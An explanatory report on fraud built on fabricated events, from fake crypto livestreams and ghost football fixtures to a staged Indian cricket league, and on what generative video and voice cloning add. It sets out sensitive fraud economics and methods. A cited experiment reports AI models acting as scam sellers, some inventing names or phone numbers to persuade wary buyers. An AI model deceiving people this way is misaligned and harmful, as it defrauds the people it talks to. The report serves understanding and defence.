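# Generative AI and the fabrication of entire fake events for fraud

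## What a fabricated event is and how it makes money

Fraudsters have long invented events, such as football matches, product launches and business meetings, to take money from people who believe they are real. Generative AI now produces much of what the victims see and hear. In a case that came to light in November 2026, scammers ran a YouTube livestream that appeared to show Tesla demonstrating a flying car. The video showed an AI-made Elon Musk, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and a QR code, and the scammers promised to send back double whatever a viewer paid in. Within about two hours, hundreds of customers of Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, tried to pay. According to CyberSec24's *Fake Elon Musk Livestream Pushes $4.7 Million Crypto Scam* (2026), Coinbase's fraud system blocked about 91% of the attempted transfers, worth $4.7 million. Cryptocurrency transfers are irreversible,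 and if that share is by value, a little under half a million dollars got through.

A fabricated event is an occurrence that someone presents as real, with its own footage or records, although it did not happen or did not happen as shown. Unlike a rumour, it gives doubters something to look at. The definition includes false footage of a real event. *YouTube ran highlights for Club World Cup games before they were played* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a video of supposed highlights from Manchester City against Juventus in Orlando, with a 3-2 score, that more than 700,000 people had watched before the real match kicked off. City's coach wore a puffer jacket in the Florida summer, and the commentators named a goalkeeper who plays for Newcastle, which wears black and white stripes like Juventus. Somebody had evidently relabelled footage of an older match. The video made money from the advertisements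 around it.

Match-fixing falls outside the definition because the match is real and the cameras show what happened, even though somebody has bought the result. A ghost game is a fixture that bookmakers offer for betting but that is never played. In a fake match, people take the field but pose as the named teams. Marsh (2015), in *The 'ghost game' phenomenon*, gives the example of a 2014 match between Freamunde of Portugal and Ponferradina of Spain, in which one side's players were not from the club. The fake cricket league that Indian police uncovered in 2022 was the same type of fraud. Marsh, an investigator of corruption in sport, thought inventing a fixture was far cheaper than fixing one and less likely to be discovered.

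A false endorsement invents a famous person's support for a product. Auclair's *F for fake* describes a promotional video in which an AI-made Bruno Fernandes, the Portuguese footballer, poses as brand ambassador of an illegal Vietnamese casino. During the 2026 season of the Indian Premier League, criminals used similar videos of Indian celebrities to promote illegal betting platforms across more than 1,200 web domains, and users lost an estimated ₹4.65 crore, roughly half a million US dollars. Those figures deserve some caution because they come from the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Fuel Massive IPL Betting Scam in India* (2026), an incident-database entry with a machine-written summary. The Indian videos deceived victims about who had recommended the platform, without staging an event. The Tesla stream put a false endorsement by Musk inside an invented demonstration, and the live event pressed viewers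 to act quickly.

Ordinary false news makes money from the attention its claims attract. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes one network that does this. The Star's *Global sports face challenges from 'AI slop' misinformation* (2026) describes another, whose operators announced that several American football teams had each hired the same coach at the same time.

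Some cases are borderline. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) includes AI-made content claiming that Martin Lewis, a British financial expert, was arrested for steering followers to a cryptocurrency trading platform. The claim alone is false news, possibly with a fraud behind it, but it would become a fabricated event if invented footage of the arrest were added. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake FIFA World Cup Opening Ceremony Deceives Over 1.4 Million Viewers* describes a YouTube channel that livestreamed an AI-made ceremony with elephants on the field. That event was fabricated, but the entry doesn't mention anyone losing money.

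### The four parts

A fraud of this kind has a performance, supporting evidence, an audience and a payout, but their proportions vary widely from case to case.

The performance is what people see and hear, and it can be crude. *Cryptocurrency Giveaway Scam with YouTube Live Stream* (Vakilinia, 2022) analyses a scheme in which scammers streamed an old recording of a famous person as if it were live and overlaid a giveaway announcement. During the 2022 World Cup, other people passed off video games as live matches. PC Gamer's *Streamers are tricking football fans* notes that a high camera angle and low resolution hide most of the difference, and that one channel had gained 1.25 million subscribers this way. Both are fake livestreams, meaning streams presented as live broadcasts of events they do not show.

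Supporting evidence is whatever a doubtful person finds when they check, such as a website, a fixture list, match data, a press release or a contract. It can be enough for a fraud without any performance. In February 2015, the bookmakers SBOBET and Bet365 took bets on a friendly between the Belarusian clubs Slutsk and Shakhtyor Soligorsk that never took place. SBOBET was suspicious, but it paid out after receiving an email that seemed to come from Slutsk and finding a match report on Shakhtyor's website. Shakhtyor later blamed hackers for the report. Marsh's account of the case doesn't mention any video.

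A fabricated event also needs an audience. Liu, Kappos and colleagues (2024), in *Give and Take*, recorded 2,069 cryptocurrency giveaway streams on YouTube between July 2023 and January 2024. The median channel behind them had 16,800 subscribers and the largest had 19 million, probably because the scammers had hijacked an existing channel. In 93% of cases the title, description or channel name contained a cryptocurrency keyword, which put the stream in front of people already searching for the subject. A platform's ranking can also bring in viewers. According to TechRadar's *A fake Jensen Huang Nvidia keynote pushing a crypto scam*, YouTube's algorithm boosted the fake keynote over the real one. When the target is a bookmaker, the audience may be just one data scout, who is paid to report a match live to a company that sells the data to bookmakers, and whoever at the bookmaker decides that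 the fixture is genuine.

The payout is how money reaches the fraudster, such as a transfer to a wallet, a fee for access to a stream, a winning bet or a profitable trade. When viewers pay, they usually make an approved payment, meaning that the account holder makes it willingly because of the deception. The bank or exchange therefore receives a genuine instruction from its real customer.

Generative AI can produce nearly all of a fake event's performance and much of its supporting evidence. A deepfake is video, an image or audio that AI has made or altered to depict a real person saying or doing something they did not. A voice clone is an AI imitation of a particular person's voice. Synthetic commentary is commentary that AI writes and speaks, either in advance or while the video plays. In the YouTube network that DFRLab examined, scripts, narration, thumbnails and video descriptions showed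 signs of AI, and on at least one channel the operators had left a chatbot's framing text in the descriptions.

AI's contribution is harder to judge because fraudsters seldom rely on it alone. *AI Voice Faked Streamer N3ON in $260K Crypto Scam* (Stone, 2026) describes a Florida man who posed as a popular streamer and agreed to promote a new cryptocurrency. The team behind the coin sent about $260,000. They had a voice note in the streamer's cloned voice, but also a signed agreement and messages from a supposed representative, which a forger could have produced twenty years ago. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes the deepfake as a way to add trust to older scam methods, namely a fake platform, a wallet address and a deadline.

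AI helps less with finding an audience and collecting the money, because a video model supplies neither subscribers nor an account to receive stolen funds. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, divides the trade into six stages, from developing a capability to extracting the value. It finds that a small group of users who connect the stages produces most of the useful material, and that generative AI has so far entered through those same people without changing how the stages are organized. The study covers only one forum, but its findings fit the cases above.

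Watermarks and provenance records are two technical defences against fake broadcasts. A watermark is a signal hidden in generated media that a matching detector can read, so it can expose a clip as the output of a particular AI tool. But an old recording of a real person, streamed as live, would carry no AI watermark. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states who made it, with what tool, and how they edited it. An honest broadcaster can use one to vouch for its own footage.

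### Who loses the money

Most often, fake events make money by getting viewers to pay. The payment may be a deposit that the scammers promise to double, as in the Tesla stream, or a fee to watch. Digital Watch's *Cybercriminals exploit World Cup hype with phishing schemes*, for example, reports on fake streaming sites that ask fans to register and pay for matches, sometimes in cryptocurrency.

The loser can also be a firm that pays out on a false result, as SBOBET did. The fraudster only has to get false information into the procedure the firm uses to decide what happened, and doesn't need to fool the public. Honest bettors who backed the other side also lose money.

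False news can also move the price of a whole market. The fraudster takes a position, publishes the fabrication, and sells to people who may never have seen it and are reacting only to the price. This can happen with shares, betting odds, and contracts on a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out according to whether an event happens. Like bookmakers, prediction markets can also be deceived directly, because each contract is settled by the word of a particular publication or body, called its resolution source. An expert in The Star's report warned that networks of AI-made sports stories could create situations that manipulate betting markets, though the report's examples are about clicks.

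### The profit formula

A fraud on viewers can be reduced to one line:

expected profit = N × q × v × (1 − b) − C

N is the number of viewers, q is the share of them who pay, v is the average payment, b is the share of the money that someone blocks before it reaches the fraudsters, and C is the cost of the operation. When the targets are bookmakers, N is the number that offer the fixture and q is the share of them that accept the result. When the target is a market, N is 1, q is the chance that the price moves, and v is the gain on the position.

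Liu and colleagues provide real values for most of this. They matched 638 payments, totalling $1.93 million, from 399 senders to the YouTube streams, or about $4,800 per payer. About 4 views in 100,000 produced a payer, which implies some ten million views and about 19 cents per view. Counting every payment to the same wallets, whether or not a stream was running around that time, gives about 2.4 times as much money. These sums include only payments that arrived, so they already exclude any that were blocked. Centralised exchanges such as Coinbase were the source of 58% of the payments the researchers traced on YouTube and Twitter. If every exchange stopped 91% of such payments, b would be about 0.53 by number of payments.

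In a hypothetical example with round figures, a stream draws 100,000 viewers, and 4 in every 100,000 send $5,000 each. These four payments total $20,000, but half of the money is blocked, so the fraudster receives $10,000. After $500 in costs, the profit is $9,500. The table changes one of these inputs at a time.

| Change | Takings after blocking | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $500 | $9,500 |
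| AI cuts the cost by nine tenths | $10,000 | $50 | $9,950 |
| Twice as many viewers pay | $20,000 | $500 | $19,500 |
| Exchanges block 90% of the money instead of 50% | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 |

Cutting the cost of the performance by 90% raises the profit by less than 5%, and eliminating it would raise the profit by just over 5%. This cost was small long before AI video, since most of the streams Liu and colleagues studied replayed a recording. If AI has made this fraud much more profitable, it has done so mainly by persuading more people to send money, or by persuading them to send more. The Tesla case suggests this may have happened. Customers of one exchange tried to send roughly $5 million in two hours, whereas 2,069 older streams together took $1.9 million in six months. But the case reached the news because it was exceptional, the $5 million counts attempted payments, and nobody can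 say what an old recording of Musk would have earned in the same slot.

This argument holds only if C is small compared with the takings. If the invented audience shrinks to 5,000, the expected takings fall to $500, so the stream makes no profit at the old cost but makes $450 at a cost of $50. Small audiences are also typical. The streams that Liu and colleagues recorded took about $930 each on average, with roughly one payer for every five streams, and 20 large payments made up half of the total. When income depends this much on a few large payments, lower costs let a fraudster run more streams and so have more chances of receiving one.

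Cost matters most when a scammer has to talk to each victim, because the cost then grows with the size of the audience. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested this on a smaller fraud, the "free" furniture advertisement whose buyer pays $70 in advance for a delivery that never comes. A human seller who spends half an hour on each buyer makes little from $70 after counting their time. Squire had ten commercial AI models play the seller in 1,200 conversations, with the same model playing the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 61% of them, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Simulated buyers are poor evidence of how many real people would pay, but the cost figure applies well enough to real fraud.

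The same experiment also shows that supporting evidence affects q. Three of the four buyer types paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scheme. The fourth, a guarded buyer who wanted proof of a person who could be traced, paid in only 21%. Some models persuaded this buyer by inventing a name or a telephone number. Kimi gave the guarded buyer a made-up number in 16 conversations and was paid in all 16.

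## Fixtures invented for betting before generative AI

Criminals took bets on invented fixtures well before generative AI. Some staged matches for bettors to watch, and others fed false results to bookmakers, a method that needed far less video.

### The fake Indian Premier League

Shoeb Davda was a bangle seller in Molipur, a village of about 5,200 people in Gujarat, western India. In early 2022, after his businesses had failed, he spent two months in Moscow, where he played in indoor cricket matches streamed to a local betting website. After he came home, a contact he knew as Misha offered to pay for the equipment, plus $1,200 a month, if he set up his own league. This account comes from Sports Illustrated's *The Wild Quest to Create a Fake Indian Cricket League* (2023), whose reporter interviewed Davda.

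Davda modelled the matches on the Indian Premier League (IPL), the country's richest cricket competition. He rented a farm plot for about $3,000 a year, mowed it, laid a mat as the pitch and hung halogen lamps from ten poles for play after dark. He bought five high-definition cameras and built a scaffold for the main one. According to Firstpost (2022), police said he promised 21 farm labourers and unemployed young men 400 rupees (about $5) a match. A villager with a job might earn $3 a day at the time. A match took about 45 minutes, and Davda aimed for three a day. Between matches the players changed shirts and returned as different teams.

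According to NDTV's *Fake "IPL" Set Up In Gujarat To Dupe Russian Punters* (2022), the broadcast showed close-ups of the players and never the whole field, and the gang downloaded its crowd noise from the internet. The commentator was a man from Meerut, near Delhi, who could imitate Harsha Bhogle, one of India's best-known cricket commentators. Rediff's *Fake T20 league taking bets from Russia busted in Gujarat* (2022) notes that the organisers also registered the tournament on CricHeroes, a cricket scoring app. A bettor who looked it up would have found a listing that matched the video.

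Tight framing also made the matches easy to fix. When a batter hit the ball out of shot, viewers learned where it had gone only from the umpire's signal and the commentary. Bets came in over the messaging app Telegram from Moscow, Tver and Voronezh. In a tin hut beside the field, one screen showed the bets and another showed Misha's instructions, which the men in the hut passed to the umpires by walkie-talkie. The umpires told a bowler to bowl slowly, or a batter to get out. Sometimes they simply signalled six runs, the equivalent of a home run, for a ball the batter had missed.

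Organisers who both take the bets and choose the winner can wait to see how much is staked on each team before deciding the result. Suppose bettors stake 60,000 rupees on one team and 40,000 on the other, at even odds. If the more popular team wins, the organisers owe 120,000 rupees and lose 20,000. If the other team wins, they owe 80,000 and keep 20,000. In one exchange that Sports Illustrated quotes, someone in the hut asked Misha whether he wanted the Punjab Giants to win, and he named their opponents.

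Achal Tyagi, the district police chief, said in Indian Masterminds' *How Mehsana Police Busted A Fake IPL T20 Scam* that the league's players grew suspicious within two or three days because people kept telling them how many runs to score. Word reached police informers, and officers questioned the players and an umpire before raiding the ground during a "quarter-final". In none of the accounts does a viewer expose the league. Sports Illustrated dates the raid to 16 June 2022, but a police inspector quoted by Rediff said 7 July. Police charged the organisers with conspiracy and gambling offences, and a year later a police source expected the authorities to drop the case.

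The gang had received about 300,000 rupees, a little under $3,800, through *angadias*, the couriers who traditionally carry cash between Indian states, Quartz reported. Business Standard's *Cons host fake IPL matches in Gujarat's village, took bets from Russians* describes this as a first instalment that had only just arrived. Some of it may not have come from bets, because, according to police reports, some of Davda's start-up money had also come through *angadias*. The 300,000 rupees didn't cover the costs. Police valued the seized equipment at 321,000 rupees, and Tyagi put Davda's total funding at 800,000. At three matches a day, the promised wages alone would have used up 300,000 rupees in twelve days. The players told Sports Illustrated that they were never paid, and Davda said the Russians never gave him the promised payout.

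Accounts also differ on who was deceived. In The Irish Times' *Not cricket* (2022), Tyagi describes unsuspecting betting operations in Russia, and Rediff's report also says the gang took bets from bookmakers, but most others say the victims were ordinary bettors. Sports Illustrated's reporting suggests that the bookmaker may have been part of the scheme. Misha told its reporter on Telegram that his name was Andrey and that he was a broadcast engineer for 1xBet, a very large online bookmaker that isn't allowed to operate in Britain, the United States and several other countries. The "live" page of 1xBet's site carried many matches between unskilled players in empty halls. A 1xBet spokesperson said that all games on the site were fair but declined to explain how the company checked them. If Andrey was telling the truth, people inside a bookmaker directed the league and only the bookmaker's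 customers were deceived. This depends on his word alone, and the police in Gujarat admitted that they had never tried to call him.

Two related leagues relied more on supporting evidence. After the Molipur arrests, police near Meerut arrested two men over a league that they said had run there for four to five months. Its organisers paid local men to play but entered the names of professional cricketers on CricHeroes, according to ThePrint's *After Gujarat, now fake cricket league with Russian, Pakistan link busted*. The alleged ringleader told Sports Illustrated that his league in Meerut had failed, partly because monkeys kept chewing through the cables.

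The other league, the "Uva Premier League T20", was supposedly played in the city of Badulla in Sri Lanka. FanCode, an Indian sports streaming service, showed two of its matches on 29 June 2020. The players were local men in a village near Chandigarh, in northern India. They wore shirts with Sri Lankan cricketers' names and, because of Covid-19, face masks, according to The Sunday Times' *Phantom 'Uva T20 Premier League' played in India*. The organisers hung up Sri Lankan advertisements and used tents to block the view into the ground. FanCode said that it had asked for proof, and that the organisers supplied a letter of approval from the Uva cricket association and an email that seemed to come from Sri Lanka's national board. Scroll.in quotes FanCode as saying that both were forged. One of the advertised captains had called the tournament fake on Twitter the day before, but FanCode stopped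 streaming only when the real board's lawyers contacted it. Police arrested two men, but nobody established how much people had bet.

### How a data scout's report reaches a bookmaker

Bookmakers offer odds on far more matches than are televised. For smaller matches they depend on data scouts, and Marsh notes that many lower-level matches have only one. The scout reports each goal, corner and red card through a data company in real time, and the bookmakers adjust their odds accordingly.

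Scouts often influence whether bookmakers offer a match. League fixtures are easy to find, but clubs, particularly in eastern Europe, don't always publicise friendlies, so local scouts offer to cover them. The person who vouches for a fixture may therefore also be the only one reporting its score. Menary (2020), in *Friendly matches between clubs are wide open for match-fixing*, adds that once one operator takes bets on a match, others, especially in Asia, list it too for fear of losing customers. In the profit formula, this copying raises N, the number of bookmakers exposed, at no cost to the fraudster.

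Friendlies also make fraud harder to spot from betting patterns. Line-ups are often unavailable and each side's strength is uncertain, so a sudden change in the odds may have an innocent explanation.

Before they invented matches, corrupt scouts delayed reports of goals in real ones. A scout might earn about €50 for a match, and a criminal would offer €300 to €500 for reporting a goal some 30 seconds late, which left time to bet on it after it had gone in. Marsh believed that in the three years or so before 2015 some scouts and the criminals who controlled them had moved on to making up whole matches, including the team news beforehand and the press report afterwards. They often announced a late change of venue so that honest scouts would decide the journey wasn't worth it.

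Betting on invented fixtures dates back to at least the early 1970s, when a Las Vegas gambler called Pete White made up a college basketball game. He got it into the schedule and onto the bookmakers' boards, bet on it, had false scores sent over the wire service and collected his winnings. VICE's *How Gamblers Use 'Ghost Matches' to Make a Killing* takes the story from the memoir of a former Las Vegas bookmaker, who wrote that White returned the money and told the bookmakers to do their homework.

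### Freamunde, Slutsk and the Azov Cup

On 4 August 2014, several bookmakers took bets on a friendly between Freamunde of Portugal and Ponferradina of Spain. Freamunde's own website had listed the match for ten in the morning on a pitch about 60 kilometres away, although the club had played a cup match the evening before. RunningBall, a company that sold match data to bookmakers, sent a scout, who watched the game and reported a 2-1 win for Ponferradina. The website then published the same result. Scott, in *A ghost game and the corruption threat to football*, quotes the local club president who had rented out the pitch and who remembered "a fun game among friends".

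Francesco Baranca, who ran Federbet, a firm that watched betting markets for the Spanish league, noticed that morning that the odds pointed heavily to a 2-1 Ponferradina win. When the match ended 2-1, he alerted the league, which telephoned the club. Hill reports in *The Ghosts Fixed the Match* that an astonished official replied that his players were having breakfast in Ponferrada.

Sources disagree on whether this was a ghost game. The Spanish league said the match never took place, according to a Reuters report reproduced in LawInSport's *Match-fixing update* (2014), and Hill and VICE treat it as a ghost game. Scott and Marsh say that people did play, under false names. The best witness is the man who rented out the pitch, and his account is broadly consistent with the league's statement, since the two real clubs never met. So the match was fake, and the scout was the first person it deceived.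 RunningBall said it had found no evidence that the scout had done anything improper.

No source gives a total for the losses, and who bore them depended on how each bookmaker responded. Betfair, an exchange on which customers bet against one another, voided every bet, so a fraudster there would have got back only the stake. Gala Coral honoured the winning bets and refunded the losing ones, according to Gambling Update (2014), a blog that reposts trade news. This was generous to honest customers, but it also let anyone who had known the score in advance keep their winnings at Gala Coral's expense.

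RunningBall's owner told Scott that it knew of only one other such incident among the 156,000 matches it had covered since June 2012. This was a friendly in Armenia in January 2014 between Ulisses Yerevan and Gandzasar. The clubs were at training camps 300 kilometres apart that day, but RunningBall's scout still sent data. A scout who reports on an empty field must be making the match up, whereas the impostors in Portugal could have fooled an honest scout. A website posing as one club's official site had listed the Armenian fixture, and Marsh traced it to a former scout but couldn't establish whether any bookmaker had paid out. The count of two includes only the matches that somebody noticed.

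Nobody disputes that the February 2015 friendly between the Belarusian clubs Slutsk and Shakhtyor Soligorsk, on which SBOBET paid out, was never played. In the invented story, Shakhtyor, the clear favourites, were 1-0 up and had missed a penalty before Slutsk scored twice in the last minutes. Anyone who knew the script could have backed Slutsk while they were losing, when the odds against them would have been longest. SBOBET and Bet365 seem to have traded normally until the supposed final whistle.

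The email and website report that satisfied SBOBET looked like separate confirmations, but there were reasons for doubt. Results websites showed that Slutsk had played only two days earlier, and a late announcement had moved the match a long way, which Marsh regards as a warning sign. The fraud came to light when both clubs denied playing, and the Belarusian football association reported it to the police and to UEFA, European football's governing body. SBOBET bore the loss on the bets it settled, and the amount isn't public.

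The fake Ukrainian fixtures of spring 2020 appeared when the pandemic had stopped nearly all sport and left bookmakers with little to offer. On 21 March a Facebook page in the name of FC Berdyansk advertised the "Azov Cup", a friendly tournament for four minor clubs. The data company Bet Genius supplied the matches to bookmakers, and BetFred, Bwin and 188Bet were among those that took bets. Four matches had supposedly been played by 27 March, when the Ukrainian football association said that all the clubs were in quarantine and had played nobody. Nicholson, in *Ukraine 'ghost' games fool bookies and punters*, puts the bets at up to £100,000 and thinks bookmakers probably paid winners before learning the matches were fake. Bet Genius apologised to its customers, and the Facebook page disappeared on 29 March.

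Bet Genius nevertheless maintained that its staff had confirmed by "audio and visual methods" that the games took place, though with stand-ins for the real teams. Baranca, by then also the Ukrainian association's ethics chief, called that impossible because the country was in lockdown and football was forbidden. SBS's *Match-fixers accused of running 'ghost tournament' during COVID-19 crisis* reports both statements. Menary later agreed with Bet Genius that the games took place, and described players pretending to belong to real clubs. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, in *It's a Ghost Town*, accepts the association's version.

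The lockdown is good evidence that the real clubs weren't playing, but much weaker evidence that nobody was. Baranca himself suggested to SBS that somebody might have hired 22 players, as Davda later did in Molipur. Bet Genius had a reason to prefer the stand-in explanation, since a ghost game would mean that its own scouts had invented everything and its checks had missed it. It gave SBS no pictures of any match. The published evidence doesn't settle whether anyone played. Either way, bookmakers and the bettors who trusted them relied on a false data feed.

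### Video for bettors, data for bookmakers

None of the accounts of the football cases mentions a broadcast. At most, a scout or a data company saw people on a pitch. The bookmakers had a data feed of goals and corners, and sometimes a website or an email, which is all they would normally have had for a minor friendly. The cricket leagues needed footage because they targeted people who wanted something to watch while they bet. The footage didn't have to convince anyone who knew cricket well. Indian Masterminds concluded that the Russian bettors were gambling for fun and had no real interest in the sport.

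A ghost game also cost much less than Molipur, which took six weeks of work and, by Tyagi's figure, roughly $10,000. The essential expense of a ghost game was bribing one scout. Charles Russell Speechlys puts the usual bribe for false or delayed data at £200 to £600 a match, although a website and a forged email might add to that.

A league on a real field also involves dozens of people who could reveal the fraud. In Molipur, some 50 villagers came to watch each day, and the players' gossip reached the police. Generated footage would remove the need for players as well as a field and cameras, so its main benefit to a fraudster might be fewer witnesses rather than lower costs. It would have changed little in the Belarusian case, where the fraudsters had no witnesses and no footage to pay for.

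## What synthetic video, voices and commentary can produce, and what they cost

Repeating the Molipur league with generated video instead of villagers would mean paying for footage by the second. In late 2026 most prices run from about 3 to 40 cents a second. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that clips of 15 to 30 seconds with built-in sound are now standard. At that length, a 45-minute match like those at Molipur would take 90 to 180 clips.

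### From a description to a clip

Most current video models are diffusion transformers. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned videos. Software compresses each video into a grid of numbers much smaller than the original pixel data, then adds random noise, ranging from a faint amount to enough to hide the video completely. The network learns to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide.

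To make a clip, a user types a description. The model starts with a grid of pure noise and removes some of the noise at each step, guided by the description. A decoder then turns the finished grid into video frames. A user can also supply a picture to use as the opening frame or to show how a person or place should look.

The transformer is the part of the network that compares every patch of the grid with every other patch, across all the frames at once. These comparisons keep a shirt red from the first second to the last. They also limit the clip's length, because their number grows with the square of its duration. A three-hour match is 720 times as long as a 15-second clip and would need about 518,000 times as many comparisons. *Vorch-Director* (2026), a paper on longer videos, gives this as the reason that a single pass can't reach even a minute.

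### Longer footage and live generation

Developers get round the limit by generating the video in chunks of a few seconds, each starting from the end of the one before. Two faults then build up, which *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) calls error accumulation and attribute drift. Error accumulation is a gradual loss of picture quality. Attribute drift is the loss of earlier content, so a player who runs out of the frame might come back with different hair.

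*InfinityEdit* (2026) attributes the drift in long videos to a mismatch between training and use. The model learns to continue from clean, real frames, but in use it has only its own slightly flawed output to continue from, so each chunk inherits the flaws of the one before. *Clean Forcing* (2026) reports that this can produce oversaturated frames with no texture within seconds. The researchers found that none of the existing remedies they tested reduced the drift at 50 seconds. Their own remedy trains a correction on the model's short clips, which end before any drift sets in. Long runs can also freeze, and *ABot-World-0* (2026) lists stalled motion and static frames alongside changed identities.

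Commercial products have the same limit. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* announced a feature that continues an existing video from where it stops. OpenRouter, which resells many firms' models, lists the feature's maximum as 40 seconds in total in its *Video Generation Models* catalogue. TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* notes that the model still can't produce unrestricted long video in one pass.

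A broadcast match consists of many shots, which partly solves the problem of accumulating errors because the model can start afresh at each cut. But the players' appearance can then change from clip to clip unless something keeps it constant. A three-hour cricket match is 360 clips of 30 seconds, or 720 of 15, and each player has to look the same in every clip that shows them. Reference images help. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 50 reference images, videos and sounds, according to OpenRouter.

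Live fraud also requires video that can be changed while people are watching. At Molipur, the pictures had to follow results that the organisers chose as the bets came in. Unlike a finished recording, a real-time model can in principle do this, because it generates frames about as fast as people watch them and can take new instructions along the way. Engineers get this speed by having the model refer only to earlier frames and by training it to remove noise in a few large steps instead of many small ones.

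*Helios* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion parameters that produces 19.5 frames a second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, compared with 24 frames a second for film. The model can make videos about a minute long, partly because its developers simulated drift during training. 王 (2026), in *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？*, a Chinese article on the video industry, describes PixVerse R1, released in January 2026, as the first real-time model with 1080p video.

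Somebody who prepares a clip in advance can generate it several times and keep the best version, but viewers of a stream generated in real time see the first attempt. Even one moving person is difficult to generate for long. *LiveAnimate* (2026), on live animation of a human figure, points out that the general remedies for drift don't settle which earlier poses a system should keep when it has only a fraction of a second to work.

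### What a convincing match demands

A generated ball has to move like a real one. *PhysQ2QBench* (2026) tests whether generated video follows physics, using 594 inputs and 23 tasks that range from motion to optics and heat. It relies on ratios because the distances in a generated video have no known scale in metres. An object dropped from rest falls three times as far in the second of three equal time intervals as in the first, and five times as far in the third, whatever the zoom. A ball flying towards the camera distorts these ratios because it looks larger as it approaches, so the benchmark corrects for depth. This correction cut the measurement error from 12.5% to 4.6% on motion-capture data.

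On the benchmark's basic visual level, two proprietary models averaged 3.41 out of 5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 2.53. The gap suggests that a fraudster who uses a downloaded model to avoid a company's checks gives up some realism, although most of the tasks don't involve balls, so the scores don't measure football specifically. Viewers may not care much about the difference. In the ranking that gen-ai.news describes, people compared clips without knowing which model had made them, and an open-weight model finished in the top three. The physics researchers also point out that a falling ball can look convincing while accelerating at the wrong rate.

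Generating realistic human movement is a separate problem. *HumanScore* (2026) grades generated people on their anatomy, joint movement and the forces their movement implies, because a realistic picture can still show an impossible action. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) found that none of the leading platforms produced the dances its reporters requested. A fast bowler's action is just as specific as a dance, and cricket followers see it many times in an innings. The Markup's results date from January 2026, before several of the models priced below came out, so they may understate what the newest models can do.

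Each player in a fake match must also look like the same person throughout. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) includes a test prompt that gives an idea of what researchers considered difficult in October 2026. The prompt describes a youth football match filmed from a high stadium camera, with twelve visible players, five of whom have specified shirt numbers. The players converge near the ball and overlap at about nine seconds, then separate at about twelve seconds, when each must still have the right number, hair and face. A full match has 22 players, and they bunch together at corners.

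*SVI-Bench* (2026) tests whether generated players go where they are supposed to. It gives a model the opening frame of a real match, the real background with all the players erased, and the path each player should follow. The score measures how well the area each generated player occupies overlaps the correct area, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The paper's own model scored 0.513 on basketball. Two boxes of equal size score about that when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. A casual viewer wouldn't notice, because they don't know where the player was meant to be. The error matters more if a data feed has already reported a tackle, or if a foot has to meet a ball.

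High consistency scores can also mislead. *PhysStream* (2026) warns that a video in which objects barely move automatically scores high, because little in it changes. A clip of players standing for an anthem could therefore score very well even if the model that made it could not keep players consistent while they run, as they do for much of a match.

Ordinary editing software can lay a score and clock over any picture, but keeping them consistent with the footage is harder. If the script has a shot going wide and the model shows it going in, somebody has to notice and either generate the clip again or change the score. The clock must also run continuously across hundreds of separately generated clips, and the daylight should fade to match.

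Simulating several camera angles is harder still. A broadcaster shows a goal from the main stand and then replays it from behind the net. If a model generates the two views separately, they may differ in the keeper's dive or the defender's position. In 42 of 48 comparisons in the physics benchmark, models scored lower on relations between separate instances than on relations within a single instance, which hints at this kind of weakness. The Molipur gang avoided the problem by never showing the full field.

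For faking a whole match, video game footage still works better than a video model. A game engine holds one record of the match, with the position of the ball and every player, and draws any camera view from that record, so the score, the shirts and the replays always agree. This helps explain why the people who passed off games as live matches in 2022 needed only a high camera angle and a blurry picture. Lawful broadcasters are now bringing live sport and video games closer together. Pennington (2026), in *Gap Between Live Sports and Gaming Nears Primetime*, reports tests of animated and game-style versions of live matches by EA Sports, the broadcaster Sky and the German Bundesliga.

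### Voices and commentary

A speech model is trained on recordings of many speakers to turn text into speech. To clone a voice, it derives a numerical description of that voice from a sample of the person talking, then uses the description to generate speech from new text in the same voice. With a voice clone, the Molipur gang would not have needed an impersonator.

Total Gaming Network's *Sports Commentator Says NHL 27 is Using Gen-AI Voiceover for In-Game Commentary* reports that, according to the commentator himself, EA Sports will use generative AI to add lines in his voice to its ice hockey game. Video models increasingly have the same ability. *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, describes AI dramas in which a character's voice changes from one moment to the next. The Chinese model Vidu Q4 Preview addresses this by accepting up to three sample recordings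 and reproducing their sound. A fake match would need the same feature, because a model that generates the sound separately for each clip could change the commentator's voice every 15 seconds.

Synthetic commentary usually starts with either pictures or match data, which a language model turns into sentences and a speech model reads aloud. Match data is easier to work from because an entry such as "foul, number 8, 31st minute" already gives the foul and the player, whereas a system that works from pictures must first recognise them.

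In *Every game now has a two-voice commentary* (2026), basketball.casa, a website that simulates basketball games for people to watch, describes how it generates commentary. Voicing a complete game from scratch took close to an hour, longer than the game itself. Now a language model writes phrases in advance for each kind of play, and a speech model voices every phrase and name once. When a game ends, software picks the phrases that fit the plays, inserts the names and joins the pieces, which takes a couple of minutes. One full game has about 370 lines of commentary, up from about 170. The site says the joined speech can sound choppy.

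Software also checks every line against the record of the game and drops any line that mentions a player who wasn't in the play. The fake Club World Cup highlights, whose commentators named another club's goalkeeper, would have failed that check. But the check only works because the site has a correct record of every play, and somebody who relabels old footage would have to write that record themselves.

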